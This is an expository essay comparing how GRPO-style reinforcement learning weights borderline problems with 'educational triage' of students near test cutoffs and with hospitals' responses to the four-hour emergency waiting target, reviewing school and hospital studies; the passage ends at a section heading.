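In Bay and Yearick's figures for Big-Math, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 24.7% of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO in the large-group limit. The gap was much smaller in a simulation with groups of 8, where the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. This is because zero-variance groups, in which all answers pass or all fail, cancel much of the extra weight that GRPO would otherwise give to these problems.

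### Where the likeness to schools ends

In the school model, teaching one student doesn't change what the others know, but a language model uses one network for all problems, so an update from one problem also changes its answers to others. The model can therefore improve on a problem with almost no weight by learning from similar, easier ones. This effect is stronger between some subjects than others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on other subjects mostly left it at around 30%. Training on other subjects helped more with mathematics and science.

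Sharing can also do harm. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a single update can raise the pass rate on some problems and lower it on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, as training raised average accuracy, the model became less likely to produce correct solutions it had previously found for other problems. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trained models on one problem at a time, relearning one skill sometimes suppressed another.

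This interference can affect problems the model has already mastered, because zero-variance groups do nothing to preserve its answers to them. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a model had just solved 16 times out of 16. After one more update, its accuracy on them averaged about 95%. They attribute the drop to drift caused by learning from other problems. But some of the drop would appear even if the model had not changed. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.95 has a 44% chance of producing 16 right answers in a row, and a second set of rollouts would still average 95%. The measured drop therefore probably overstates how much the model forgot.

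Pass rates change during training, so different problems become borderline over time. A hard problem with low weight is often learned later rather than never, because each small gain in its pass rate increases its weight. Suppose each problem had its own separate skill number and groups were very large. With a weight of p(1 − p), going from a pass rate of 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 8.1 times as long as going from 0.1 to 0.5. With GRPO's weight, it would take about 3.7 times as long. If the model never solved a problem, its pass rate would stay at zero unless learning on other problems helped. A problem that improves slowly may still be unsolved when training stops.

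Problems also lose their weight as the model masters them. In Liao and colleagues' training run, the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts grew to about a quarter of each batch. Most of the others had very high or very low pass rates, and few were near 0.5. A problem at 0.5 has the largest weight, but such problems may account for only a small part of what the model learns. In Big-Math, problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 make up 17.5% of GRPO's total weight in the large-group limit.

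The school in Neal and Schanzenbach's model plans ahead, so it may give a weak student a whole course of lessons even when the first lesson alone is not worthwhile. Gradient training instead takes small steps whose size depends only on the current slope. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed an idealized version of GRPO that jumps at each round to the best model for the current advantages, with a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model. His formula implies that the log-odds of solving a problem with pass rate p end up 1/(β√(p(1 − p))) above their starting value, so very hard and very easy problems move furthest, the reverse of the usual pattern. This result requires a model that can adjust to each problem separately and an algorithm that knows every pass rate exactly, and real training has neither. But it shows that the concentration on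 borderline problems comes from taking small steps in a particular kind of model as well as from the reward.

Finally, a small update can be sensible when the information is poor. Heckel and colleagues note that gradients for hard problems are unreliable, and that easy problems bring diminishing returns. If one rollout in eight is right, everything the model learns about how to succeed comes from that one answer, which may have been a lucky guess. The group also makes the problem look easier than it is. At a true pass rate of 0.01, any mixed group of 8 shows a rate of at least 0.125, more than 12 times the true rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that small mixed groups distort the advantages in this way, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the distortion. Giving such problems more weight would amplify the errors along with the signal. In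 Heckel and colleagues' experiments, extra weight on hard problems helped models that started with almost no skill but made no real difference to models that were already fairly good.

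## What teachers and hospital staff report doing

Test scores and waiting times can show that borderline cases did better than others, but not that anyone chose to favor them. So researchers have sat in on staff meetings and asked teachers, managers and nurses how they decide whom to help. They have learned much more about schools than about hospitals.

### English schools and the grade C line

In the 1990s, league tables ranked English secondary schools by the share of students who earned a grade C or above in at least five GCSEs, the exams students sit at 16. David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell spent two years in two schools that were trying to climb these tables, and published their findings as *Rationing Education* (2000). According to Thompson's (2020) summary for sociology students, they followed two year groups from age 14 to 16, using observation, interviews and the schools' own documents.

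Both schools sorted students by their chance of getting five good grades. Gillborn and Youdell called this "educational triage", after the way battlefield medics ration treatment. In *Weakest not at the table*, a TES article for teachers, they reported that students on the border between a D and a C got extra support from teachers and one-to-one mentoring. One teacher told them that "Cs are worth very much more than anything below a C". The schools worked hard to recruit likely high achievers but gave them less attention than before once they had enrolled. Students who seemed unable to reach five Cs went into the bottom sets, where they had less experienced teachers and fell further behind. The rationing therefore affected ordinary lessons, not only extra ones as in Neal and Schanzenbach's model.

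Triage also requires teachers to guess who could pass, and any bias in their guesses affects who gets help. At one of the schools, a large comprehensive in outer London, 33.2% of white students (99 students) were in the top ability band, compared with 5.6% of Black students (two out of about 36). Gillborn and Youdell argued that teachers expected less of Black students, although most of the teachers believed in equal opportunities. The banding figures don't prove this by themselves, because Black students also scored lower on the school's ability tests. But part of the researchers' argument was that staff trusted those tests too much.

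Many subjects had two versions of the exam, and students who took the easier one could get no more than a C. The cap did not hurt the school in the league table, because a C counted as much as the top grade, but it could keep a student from getting a higher grade. Since 2016 England's main measures have given schools credit for grades at every level, but the government still publishes the share of students who reach grade 5 in English and mathematics. Thompson suspects that some of the old attention to the C/D border has moved to the grade 5 border.

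### "Bubble kids" in Texas

Jennifer Booher-Jennings, then a graduate student at Columbia University, spent months in an urban elementary school in Texas and described it in *Below the bubble* (2005). She kept the school's name secret in exchange for access. Texas rated schools by how many students passed a state test. Passing generally meant getting 65 to 70% of the questions right.

*TAKS push not so equal*, Benton's newspaper column about the study, describes how teachers sorted students using a practice test in the fall. They divided them into those who would pass, those just below the passing score ("bubble kids") and "remedial" students further down. The bubble kids got sessions with the reading specialist, small-group work in class, and tutoring after school and on Saturdays. Even the librarians and the gym teacher gave them extra reading time. The remedial students got little of this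 help.

The teachers' reasoning was close to the economists' model. One pointed out that a child whose score rose from 22 to 40 would still be nowhere near a pass, while a child at 60 was "in shooting range". Another said that a girl who had scored 25% would need two years to pass, "so there's really no hope for her". Benton notes that these children were in third grade, so most were eight or nine. Two years is a reasonable time to teach a child of that age to read properly, and it was too long only because teachers' results came out every spring. Nearly all the teachers also complained that colleagues in earlier grades had sent them badly prepared students, but those colleagues may have had the same reason to pass over the weakest.

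The school also sorted students by whether their results counted toward its rating. When Texas rated a school, it left out students who had arrived after a date in October and some students in special education. Staff called the students who counted "accountable". At one Dallas elementary school in 2005, late arrivals made up 20% of students. *Is TAKS approach fair?*, another newspaper column, reports a planning meeting in which a teacher asked whether she needed to worry about a boy who was not accountable, and a colleague told her not to. A teacher with ten such students in her class said she had put them "on the back burner". Booher-Jennings also found teachers making special education referrals for students who might lower the school's rating.

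The treatment of late arrivals is the clearest sign that the rating drove these choices. A teacher who spends less time on a very weak reader may believe that the time helps other students more. That belief can't explain neglecting a child who moved to the district in November and may be as close to passing as anyone in the class.

Booher-Jennings attributed this to the district and the wider school system rather than to callous teachers. She argued that the system treated high scores as the definition of good teaching, which changed how teachers saw themselves and one another. In a later newspaper commentary, *No Child's mandates failing some students*, she wrote that educators who practice triage are doing what the law calls for, and that policymakers should answer for it.

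### After-school places in Chicago and a list in Rockville

White and Rosenbaum (2007) studied how a Chicago school with many poor students responded to the district's 1996 accountability system. Staff aimed a new after-school program at students near important cutoffs. Neal and Schanzenbach, who summarize the study, regard it as clear evidence that teachers and administrators deliberately moved resources away from low-performing students.

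Diamond and Spillane describe a program of this kind in more detail in *High Stakes Accountability in Urban Elementary Schools*, drawing on interviews and on 50 to 70 days of fieldwork per school in 1999–2000. At a school they call Field, which was on probation for low scores, an administrator used past test results to choose one class per grade for two hours of tutoring, three afternoons a week. Others could come, but the school sought out those closest to the national norm. The assistant principal told staff that these students, who were near the cutoff, had "the most potential to improve". An outside adviser to the school said principals knew that the district would judge them as failing if their schools stayed on probation, even if their students had made progress.

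Diamond and Spillane chose the four schools in this study from a larger project on school leadership because they had the highest and lowest scores in the project, not because anyone had noticed triage there. Of the two schools on probation, only Field singled out borderline students. The other concentrated on reading and on the grades whose scores mattered most. The two high-scoring schools tried to help students at all levels. This fits the idea that pressure on the school matters, although the high-scoring schools also seem to have been better able to analyze their results and act on them.

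Fifth-grade teachers at Baxter, one of the high-scoring schools, were pleased that a larger share of students scored at or above the national norm. They then found that the gains came from students who had moved from the second quarter of the national range to the third, just across the norm. They concluded that they had probably been teaching to the middle of the class without meaning to. In response, the school taught whole-class lessons at a higher level and gave extra tutoring to students who didn't follow the first time. As at Baxter, gains in test records can cluster around a cutoff without anyone deciding to aim for it.

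*The Real Story in Schools Struggling with NCLB* (Davis, 2007) summarizes a Washington Post report about a middle school in Rockville, Maryland. The principal asked teachers to list their students and cross out those who would pass the state tests easily and those who were very unlikely to pass. The students left on the list got extra tutoring. "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass," one staff member said. Neal and Schanzenbach quote this passage as the most striking description of what their model predicts.

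### How much the school accounts can prove

The accounts come from different school systems, and several include staff explaining their own decisions, so there is little doubt that some schools practiced triage on purpose. It is much harder to say how many did. Davis remarks that schools rarely let such details out, so the practice could be more common than the reports suggest. The reported schools could also be extreme, since researchers interested in triage have a reason to study schools where they can already see it. Benton had talked to dozens of Texas teachers who did something similar, but a columnist's contacts are not a random sample. Booher-Jennings wrote in her commentary that "many schools" gave practically all their resources to bubble kids, a much broader claim than observation of one school can support. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* treats triage as a serious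 possibility but cautions that press reports of it rest almost entirely on anecdotes.

Observers also cannot see what the neglected students would have learned under another reward. These studies began after the cutoffs were in place, and a child scoring 25% might have had little extra help before then too. A new after-school program can leave out the weakest students without taking anything from them, but small-group work during class uses time that the teacher could have spent on others. To tell whether weak students did worse under the reward, researchers need scores from before and after it was introduced, broken down by students' earlier performance.

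### Hospitals

The closest hospital parallel to a teacher giving up on a student is a manager who stops trying to meet a target. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, analyzed interviews from 2017–2018 with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario, Canada. A government agency there set targets for regional networks of hospitals, graded each network green, yellow or red on every measure, and ranked them. Administrators at the agency said that networks lost motivation if they felt they would never reach the provincial benchmark. The administrators were describing other people's motivation.

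Someone from a network described triage more directly, though of measures rather than patients. The network set aside an indicator that it had little hope of improving because of local conditions, and worked on those it could improve, to avoid coming 14th in the rankings. The ranking gave it a reason to do this even without a cutoff. A cancer network employee had also heard that patients in specialties without a surgical waiting-time measure were losing priority for operations. If so, their position was much like that of the Texas students whose scores did not count.

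Some hospitals may have improved their figures without treating anyone sooner. An agency administrator described one place where more than half of patients suddenly appeared to be seen on the day of referral, and suspected that staff had changed what they recorded as the referral date. The interviews are better evidence that such things happen than of how often they happen. Evans conducted the interviews while working with the agency and asked people directly about unintended negative consequences.

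In interviews, emergency department staff mostly describe pressure to hurry with every patient. Vezyridis and Timmons (2014), in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, interviewed 28 staff in one inner-city department and concluded that the four-hour target had come to set the pace of both individual and shared work. *Perceptions and experiences of emergency department staff* reports interviews with 119 people in 16 Australian departments in 2015–2016 about a similar four-hour rule. The main themes were stress and morale, relations between groups of staff, and dealings with patients. In *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, a psychiatrist describes how rushed emergency staff sometimes treat a case as purely a mental health problem when the patient also has a physical illness that needs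 more tests. Such haste can do harm, but it isn't triage, because it doesn't depend on which patient is closest to the limit.

Kirk, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Zero to Hero*, saw staff respond to a patient who was close to the four-hour limit. They spent 200 hours observing two English emergency departments and interviewed 35 people. In the children's area, a boy was nearing the limit because a specialist from elsewhere in the hospital had not yet looked at his X-rays. A nurse tried to arrange a bed before anyone knew whether he would need one, and rang more senior staff when the specialist could not be found, while keeping up with tasks for other patients. Ward nurses refused to take the boy's details until the specialist had seen the X-rays. The specialist arrived a few minutes before the limit, and the boy went to a ward. The nurse said afterward that most ward staff don't understand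 why patients close to the limit get priority.

Kirk and colleagues were studying how nurses manage their emotions, so they did not record whether other children waited longer as a result. The boy may have benefited, since he and his increasingly upset mother had already been there for nearly four hours. He became borderline just by waiting, as any patient who stays long enough will, whereas a student does not. If the specialist had come ten minutes later, the target would have given the nurse no further reason to hurry.

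## What school records show about who gains

Chicago tested its students for years before the results carried serious consequences, so its records can show how weak, average and strong students fared once a pass-fail reward was introduced. Neal and Schanzenbach used these records to test their model and found the pattern it predicts, with the largest gains among students in the middle and none among those at the bottom. Studies elsewhere have found results ranging from the same pattern to nearly the reverse, partly because school systems differ and partly because the researchers compared different things.

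### Chicago before and after

Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2001, when low scores had few consequences for a school, with fifth graders who took it in 2002, as NCLB came in. Both groups had taken a similar low-stakes test in third grade. The researchers sorted students into ten equal groups (deciles) by their third-grade results and checked whether the 2002 students scored higher in fifth grade than 2001 students in the same decile.

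Students in the bottom two deciles did not gain. The gains were largest in the sixth decile, at about 0.13 SD in math and just under 0.1 SD in reading. A gain of 0.13 SD would move a student from the middle of the class past about 5% of the other students. The evidence of gains in the top decile was mixed.

The district's own 1996 reform produced nearly the same pattern among fifth graders tested in 1998. That reform used a different test and a different cutoff, so chance differences between groups of children would have had to produce the pattern twice. Neal and Schanzenbach also compared the fifth graders of 2004 with those of 2005, both tested under NCLB, and did not find the pattern. This makes it less likely that the method shows larger gains in the middle whenever it compares one year's students with the next year's.

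The sixth graders of 1998 also faced the much lower summer-school cutoff. According to Neal and Schanzenbach, they tended to gain more than fifth graders in every decile, and the weakest sixth and eighth graders never scored below expectation, though students in the middle still gained most. A second cutoff within reach of weak students seems to have helped them, but the scores don't show whether teachers gave them more attention or the students worked harder to avoid summer school.

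The evidence that the reward harmed the weakest fifth graders is less clear. They scored as expected or lower, depending on the subject and year, and only a lower score would suggest that schools had taken time away from them. Average scores in Chicago rose after both reforms. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that a sizeable group of students, mostly Black and Hispanic, probably got no benefit from NCLB and may have been worse off.

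### North Carolina with a low cutoff

Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen reached a very different result in North Carolina, which had two reward systems at once. Since 1996–97 the state had judged schools by growth, or how much their students' scores rose compared with a prediction. Each teacher earned $750 if the school met its prediction and $1,500 if it did much better. From 2002–03 schools also had to meet NCLB's targets, which depended on the level students reached. Many schools met one standard and missed the other, so Ladd and Lauen could separate the effects of the two kinds of pressure.

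In *Status versus Growth*, Ladd and Lauen (2009) used about 4.5 million yearly records of students in grades three to eight. They assumed that a school that had just missed a target would try harder the next year, and they compared the same students and schools in years with and without this pressure. The table gives their main estimates, in standard deviations, of how much more or less each group gained under pressure than students who had scored just above the cutoff the year before.

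| Score in the previous year | NCLB target missed, math | NCLB target missed, reading | Growth target missed, math | Growth target missed, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 SD below the cutoff | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 1.5 SD below | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 to 1 SD below | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Up to 0.5 SD below | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
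| 0.5 to 1 SD above | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 1 to 1.5 SD above | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| More than 1.5 SD above | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The top row, for students far below the cutoff, shows the largest gains of all under NCLB pressure. If schools had given up on these students, the gains would be small or negative. Ladd and Lauen found little or no evidence of triage, and they kept that conclusion when they published the study in a journal as *Status versus growth* (2010).

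The figure of 0.47 is uncertain because fewer than 1% of math scores were that low. The reading figure for the weakest students is even less certain. When the researchers compared each student's gain with those of students across the state who had started with the same score, the weakest group's reading advantage fell to almost nothing, though its math advantage remained large.

The two rewards differed most at the top. Under NCLB pressure strong readers lost ground, while under growth pressure the strongest students gained in both subjects. A growth target counts a point of progress the same at every score, so a school should put its effort wherever progress is easiest. That could be among weak students, if they improve quickly with better teaching, or among strong students, if they learn faster. In North Carolina, growth pressure seems to have helped students at both ends in math and only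 those at the top in reading. About four in five students were already above the cutoff, so growth pressure added more at the high end overall. A legislator who wants to narrow the gap between strong and weak students might prefer NCLB's cutoff for that reason. In reading, though, Ladd and Lauen judged the cutoff's net effect within schools to be negative if every student's gains count equally.

This pattern also fits Neal and Schanzenbach's model better than it first appears to, because in the model the weakest students within reach of passing get the most help. North Carolina's cutoff was low, and about a fifth of students missed it. If nearly all of them were within reach, the model would predict steadily larger gains for weaker students, as in the table. The Chicago district's cutoff was the national norm, which about half of American students miss by definition.

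### More studies without triage

In *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017), Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer compared math scores in the same grade before and after that grade began to count toward a school's NCLB target, using data from 2002–03 to 2005–06. They could do this because states phased NCLB in and had some choice over which grades counted at first. They generally found no sign that students near the cutoff had gained at the expense of much weaker ones. There were inconsistent hints of losses among the strongest students.

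This design has an advantage over comparing one city before and after one law, because the change came at different times in different grades. But the grades that did not yet count may not show what school was like without the reward. A fourth grader's score might not count this year but count the next, and a school that planned ahead would already have known which fourth graders were worth extra tutoring. That would shrink the difference Ballou and Springer were looking for. Their result also covers only math.

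In 2008, Springer had also reported no triage in a study of a single state. In that work, described in Education Next, he rejected the claim that NCLB shortchanged high-performing students there. The study used the same test that the state used to judge its schools.

Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) studied the effects of NCLB nationwide. They compared states where the law introduced school accountability with states that already had it, where the law changed little. By 2007, NCLB had raised fourth-grade math scores by about 0.23 SD on a national test that carries no consequences for schools. These scores rose among both low-scoring and high-scoring students. Dee and Jacob found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

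Their finding and Chicago's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a state's lowest scorers are not the same group as Chicago's. Many Chicago students scored well below the state average, so a child in the middle of the city's ranking could be among the weaker students in Illinois. If schools like Chicago's concentrated on such children, state figures would show gains among low scorers even if the city's weakest students had gained nothing.

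### When the cutoff rises

If a low cutoff protected weak students in North Carolina, they should have lost some of that protection when the state raised the cutoff. The state raised it in math in 2006 and in reading in 2008, because far more of its students passed the state's tests than reached the proficient level on the national one. The pass rate fell from 89% to 64% in math and from 88% to 59% in reading.

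*Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2012) compares schools under pressure because they had missed their NCLB target the year before with schools that had met it. It covers the two years before each rise in the cutoff and the two years starting with the rise. It divides students into those within half an SD of the cutoff, those further below and those further above. For borderline students in math, the apparent effect of pressure grew by 0.216 SD once the cutoff rose. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the effect of pressure on each group in each period.

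| Effect of a missed target, in SD | Math, low cutoff | Math, higher cutoff | Reading, low cutoff | Reading, higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievers | 0.07 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Borderline students | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| High achievers | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

In math, pressure under the low cutoff had about the same effect on low achievers as on borderline students. Under the higher cutoff, the effect was about 0.06 SD larger for borderline students, as the triage hypothesis predicts, but low achievers also did better under pressure than under the low cutoff. In reading, the gap between these two groups hardly changed, and the clearer difference was between borderline students and high achievers.

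"Triage" can therefore mean that borderline students gain more than others, or that others do worse than they would with no reward at all. Lauen and Gaddis found the first in math. Their math figures don't support the second, which is the more serious charge.

Some of the change may also come from who was in each group. The math cutoff moved from roughly the 11th percentile to the 36th, so a borderline student under the new rules could be much stronger than one under the old rules. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of students more than half an SD below the cutoff would have grown from about 4% to about 20%. A school that could once give each of its few very weak students a tutor might not be able to do so for a fifth of its students. The state also changed the tests at the same time. The estimate of 0.216 depends on comparing each school with itself over time, and it falls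 to 0.119 without that comparison. The gap between borderline students and low achievers changes less, from 0.07 SD with the comparison to 0.09 without it.

In the journal version, Lauen and Gaddis (2016) again reported that the gaps widened after the cutoffs rose. They considered a reward based on levels necessary for triage but not enough to cause it, and recommended that states raise their standards gradually.

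In *Measure for Measure* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Heeju Sohn report the same link between a standard's difficulty and inequality in a large urban school district. They found that educators under pressure concentrated on the students closest to proficiency. Where the standard was easier, those students were relatively weak, and the gap between strong and weak students shrank on the official test, while it grew where the standard was harder. The same behavior by teachers can therefore look like help for disadvantaged students or neglect of them, depending on how hard the standard is.

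The height of the cutoff explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. It fits the contrast between Chicago and North Carolina, the better results of Chicago's sixth graders, and the change in North Carolina after 2006. Ballou and Springer's study is harder to explain this way. An early version covered seven states with very different cutoffs, so one might expect some sign of neglect of the lowest-scoring students in the stricter states.

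### Schools within reach of their target

A school can also be so far below its own target, or so safely above it, that one more passing student wouldn't change its rating. Texas adopted its school ratings in 1993. According to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, a school with the lowest rating faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. Randall Reback used Texas records to examine whether students learned more in years when their results were more likely to change their school's rating.

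Reback found that students gained more than expected when their scores could affect their school's rating, which is why Neal and Schanzenbach count his study as support for their own. But he also found that when a school had a realistic chance of a better rating, its lowest performers gained more than expected even if they had no chance of passing. Lauen and Gaddis therefore list the same study among those that found no triage. Both descriptions are fair, because schools responded to the cutoff in ways that also benefited students who could not help them meet it.

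The effects differed between math and reading. Ladd and Lauen explain that in math, Texas schools under pressure seem to have improved basic teaching for everyone, which helped weak students and did little harm to strong ones. In reading, schools may have pulled students out of class for individual or small-group work. Students with a moderate or good chance of passing then did worse in reading. According to an Education Week blog post (2008), the students whom schools targeted for reading lost ground in math, so the students who got extra reading lessons seem to have borne part of the harm.

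Reback also found that schools put less into students in their final grade at the school in years when those students' results mattered little for the rating. A school has no later chance to benefit from what these students learn, so this is good evidence that the reward influenced the staff's choices. He did not think the results settled whether the policy was good. He wrote that anyone whose main aim was to raise the achievement of students below a minimum level could regard the policy as fairly effective.

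Simon Burgess and colleagues (2005) compared English secondary schools by how many of their students were borderline for the main exam threshold, a comparison that doesn't depend on a school's rating. Less able students made less progress in schools with many borderline students. This is what one would expect if staff have limited time, because a weak student then competes for attention with more students whose results matter more to the school. Schools with many borderline students may also differ in other ways, and the study had no records from before the league tables.

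In Washington State, John Krieg (2008) found that pressure under NCLB was associated with larger gains in the middle of the distribution than at either end, much as in Chicago.

Differences in pressure among schools could help explain why studies that pool many of them find so little triage. The share of schools that missed their yearly NCLB target ranged from under 1% in some states to more than 80% in others. Even within North Carolina, 64% of the schools that missed the NCLB target one year missed it again the next, compared with 54% of those that missed the growth target. Ladd and Lauen acknowledge that a school far below its NCLB target may have had little reason to change. Their estimates average such schools with schools that were close to passing, which would dilute any effect of triage at the latter.

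A finding by Lauen and Gaddis complicates this explanation. The effect was strongest in struggling schools, as Sparks (2012) reported in Education Week, and those are often the schools furthest from their targets. The reason may be the number of students who need help. A school with three failing students can tutor all of them, whatever its staff think of their chances, but one with three hundred has to choose whom to help.

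### Official tests and other measures

Most of these studies use the test on which schools were judged. Teachers can raise scores on that test without teaching students much they could use elsewhere, for example by drilling the kinds of questions that come up every year. If teachers drill borderline students most, scores on that test will overstate how much more those students learned.

Jennings and Sohn checked this by comparing the official test with a low-stakes test of similar skills. Harder and easier standards changed the gap between strong and weak students on the official test, but they found no such effect on the low-stakes test. They argue that educators gave students near the cutoff more practice in skills specific to the official test. This suggests that the neglected students mostly missed test preparation rather than education, although the preparation must still have taken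 time from something else.

In *Accountability, Inequality, and Achievement*, Jennings and Lauen (2016) similarly compared a large urban district's scores on the state test with its scores on an "audit" test that had no consequences for schools. Pressure generally went with higher scores on the state test, but students in schools under the most pressure lost ground on the audit test in math, a loss the state test did not show. Jennings and Lauen also report that Black students in these schools made no gains even on the state test, and that their losses on the audit test were twice those of Hispanic students.

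Results on other tests aren't always worse, however. Dee and Jacob found gains in fourth-grade math on a national test that schools had no reason to prepare for. Drilling doesn't easily explain the gains among low scorers, which are some of the best evidence that many weak students learned more math because of NCLB.

Test scores are also a poor guide to what happens to neglected students later in life. Education Next's account of Texas follows high school students from the 1990s into adulthood. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, low-scoring students did better in math, were more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. In schools trying for a higher rating, staff moved more low-scoring students into special education, where their results did not count. Those students were less likely to finish college and earned less. Both kinds of school faced a cutoff on the passing rate,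 but only the first needed its low-scoring students to pass. The second could reach the higher rating by removing them from the count.

### Lucky scores and comparison groups

A student who scores very badly on a test has often had some bad luck, and will tend to score better next time without having learned anything extra. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If luck accounts for 15% of the variation in scores, students who score 2 SD below average one year should score about 1.7 SD below average the next. That 0.3 SD rise is larger than most of the effects in these studies, so a researcher who sorts students by last year's score will find that the weakest improved, with or without a reward.

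This problem largely cancels out in the Chicago data. Both groups of fifth graders had been sorted by their third-grade scores, so any luck in those scores should fade equally in both groups, and the effect is measured only as the difference between them.

A rebound from unusually low scores is harder to rule out in North Carolina. Ladd and Lauen repeated their analysis with gains adjusted for the usual rebound from each starting score, and the math results for the weakest students did not shrink. But a school may miss its target because of a bad year, such as a flu outbreak in the week of the test or an unusually poor teacher in one grade. Its scores would then recover the next year by more than the state's average rebound, and the students with the worst results in the bad year could recover most. The adjustment doesn't remove this kind of rebound, which may account for some of the 0.47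 SD gain. However, the rebound would have to be very large to hide actual neglect of weak students in math.

Ladd and Lauen acknowledge that their comparison between schools can't show what the accountability system did to achievement overall. After 2002 every public school in North Carolina was subject to NCLB, and they compared schools that had just missed a target with those that had met it. If both groups were neglecting their weakest students equally, the comparison would not detect it. The studies by Reback and by Burgess and colleagues have the same limitation. Neal and Schanzenbach could compare students with and without the reward, but they had only one city, and other changes in Chicago's schools at the same time could have affected their results.

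Chicago's records are better evidence on whether introducing a cutoff left some students out, while North Carolina's are better evidence on what schools do when the pressure increases. Together they suggest that pass-fail rewards in schools sometimes lead to triage, but not as a general rule. Triage appears most clearly under a demanding cutoff. Even there, studies usually find that weak students gained less than borderline ones, or nothing at all, and there is less evidence that they ended up worse off.

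Almost all of this evidence comes from before 2010, when most states relied on NCLB's proficiency counts. Nearly every state has since added some measure of growth to its school ratings, so researchers have fewer chances to study proficiency counts alone. *Test-based accountability and educational equity* (2023), a more recent study of district ratings under NCLB, found that a negative rating led to poor students leaving the district's rolls. Their departure can raise a district's average score even if no student has learned more. Studies that follow individual students avoid mistaking that rise for learning, but they can lose track of the students who leave.

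## What hospital records show around waiting-time targets

English emergency departments record when each patient arrives and leaves, so researchers can examine both sides of a cutoff in much finer detail than with yearly test scores. When most hospitals were meeting the four-hour target, more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to the IFS. The most detailed study of this rush concludes that the target saved lives. Records on planned treatment are less encouraging. Many hospitals hit exactly the percentage they needed, and some eliminated long waits partly by making other patients wait longer.

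### How bunching analysis works

The four-hour target took effect across England in 2004, and there are no systematic records of earlier waits, so nobody can make the before-and-after comparison that researchers in Chicago could make with students when a reward came in. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead used bunching analysis, a method economists developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds.

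Without a target, a graph of waiting times should be smooth at four hours. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the graph, leaving out the part near the cutoff, and extends it across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. Bunching is the excess of actual departures over the curve just before the cutoff. A shortfall of the same size should follow, because patients who left sooner because of the target are missing from later times. If the curve predicts 400 departures in the hour before the cutoff and 520 patients actually left, there should be 120 fewer departures than predicted after it.

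Gruber and colleagues applied this method to 24.7 million visits by 14.7 million patients between April 2011 and March 2013. They set aside all stays between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes. They chose the start of this range by eye, at the point where the pattern began to change, and calculated the end as the point where the shortfall equaled the excess. Moving the start by 20 minutes in either direction made little difference.

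The result estimates what would happen if the same departments no longer had a reason to meet the four-hour target. It differs from a before-and-after comparison because it holds fixed the changes that hospitals had already made in response to the target. Many had hired people to watch the clock and installed software that flags patients who have waited three hours.

### Shorter waits, more admissions and fewer deaths

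A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit as in any other ten minutes, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Gruber and colleagues found no such spike at a major American hospital. They estimate that the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for affected patients, meaning those in the range they had set aside, 59 minutes for patients whom it moved from over four hours to under four hours, and 7 minutes across all visits. The last two averages imply that the target moved roughly one visit in eight to under four hours.

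The target's effect on these patients' care is harder to determine. Those who left just before four hours were unusually likely to be admitted to a ward, for two possible reasons. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of their departures to before the limit raises the admission rate there even if nobody's care changes. The researchers call this the composition effect. The target might also lead doctors to admit patients they would otherwise have watched for another hour and sent home, which the researchers call the distortion effect.

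To separate composition from distortion, Gruber and colleagues calculated what the admission rate would have been if the target had only made patients leave earlier. Suppose that 75 of every 100 patients leaving before the limit would have done so anyway, with an admission rate of 30%, and that the other 25 would have left later, with a rate of 50%. Composition alone would give a rate of 35%, and anything above that is distortion. The table shows the study's estimates after this adjustment, along with the cost and one-year death rate the IFS reports.

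| Outcome for affected patients | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +5% |
| Cost of care over 30 days | +£95 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | −0.3 percentage points | −3% |

Hospitals seem to have made the extra admissions to end patients' recorded waits within the target. The admissions led to no measurable increase in procedures or length of stay, and Gruber and colleagues describe them as placeholders. The government still paid hospitals for them, and these payments account for nearly all of the extra cost.

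About three-quarters of the absolute reduction in deaths at 30 days remained after a year. The relative reduction fell from 14% to 3%, mostly because more patients die of all causes as time passes. Without the target, about 3% of affected patients would have died within 30 days and 9% within a year. The IFS estimates that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, a projection that implies about five million affected visits. Gruber and colleagues put the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above their British benchmark of $28,000 to $42,000. Their figure assumes that the benefit lasts only a year, so the true cost may be lower. The main estimates of 21 minutes and 14% are unchanged in the journal version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023).

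### Why hurrying could save lives

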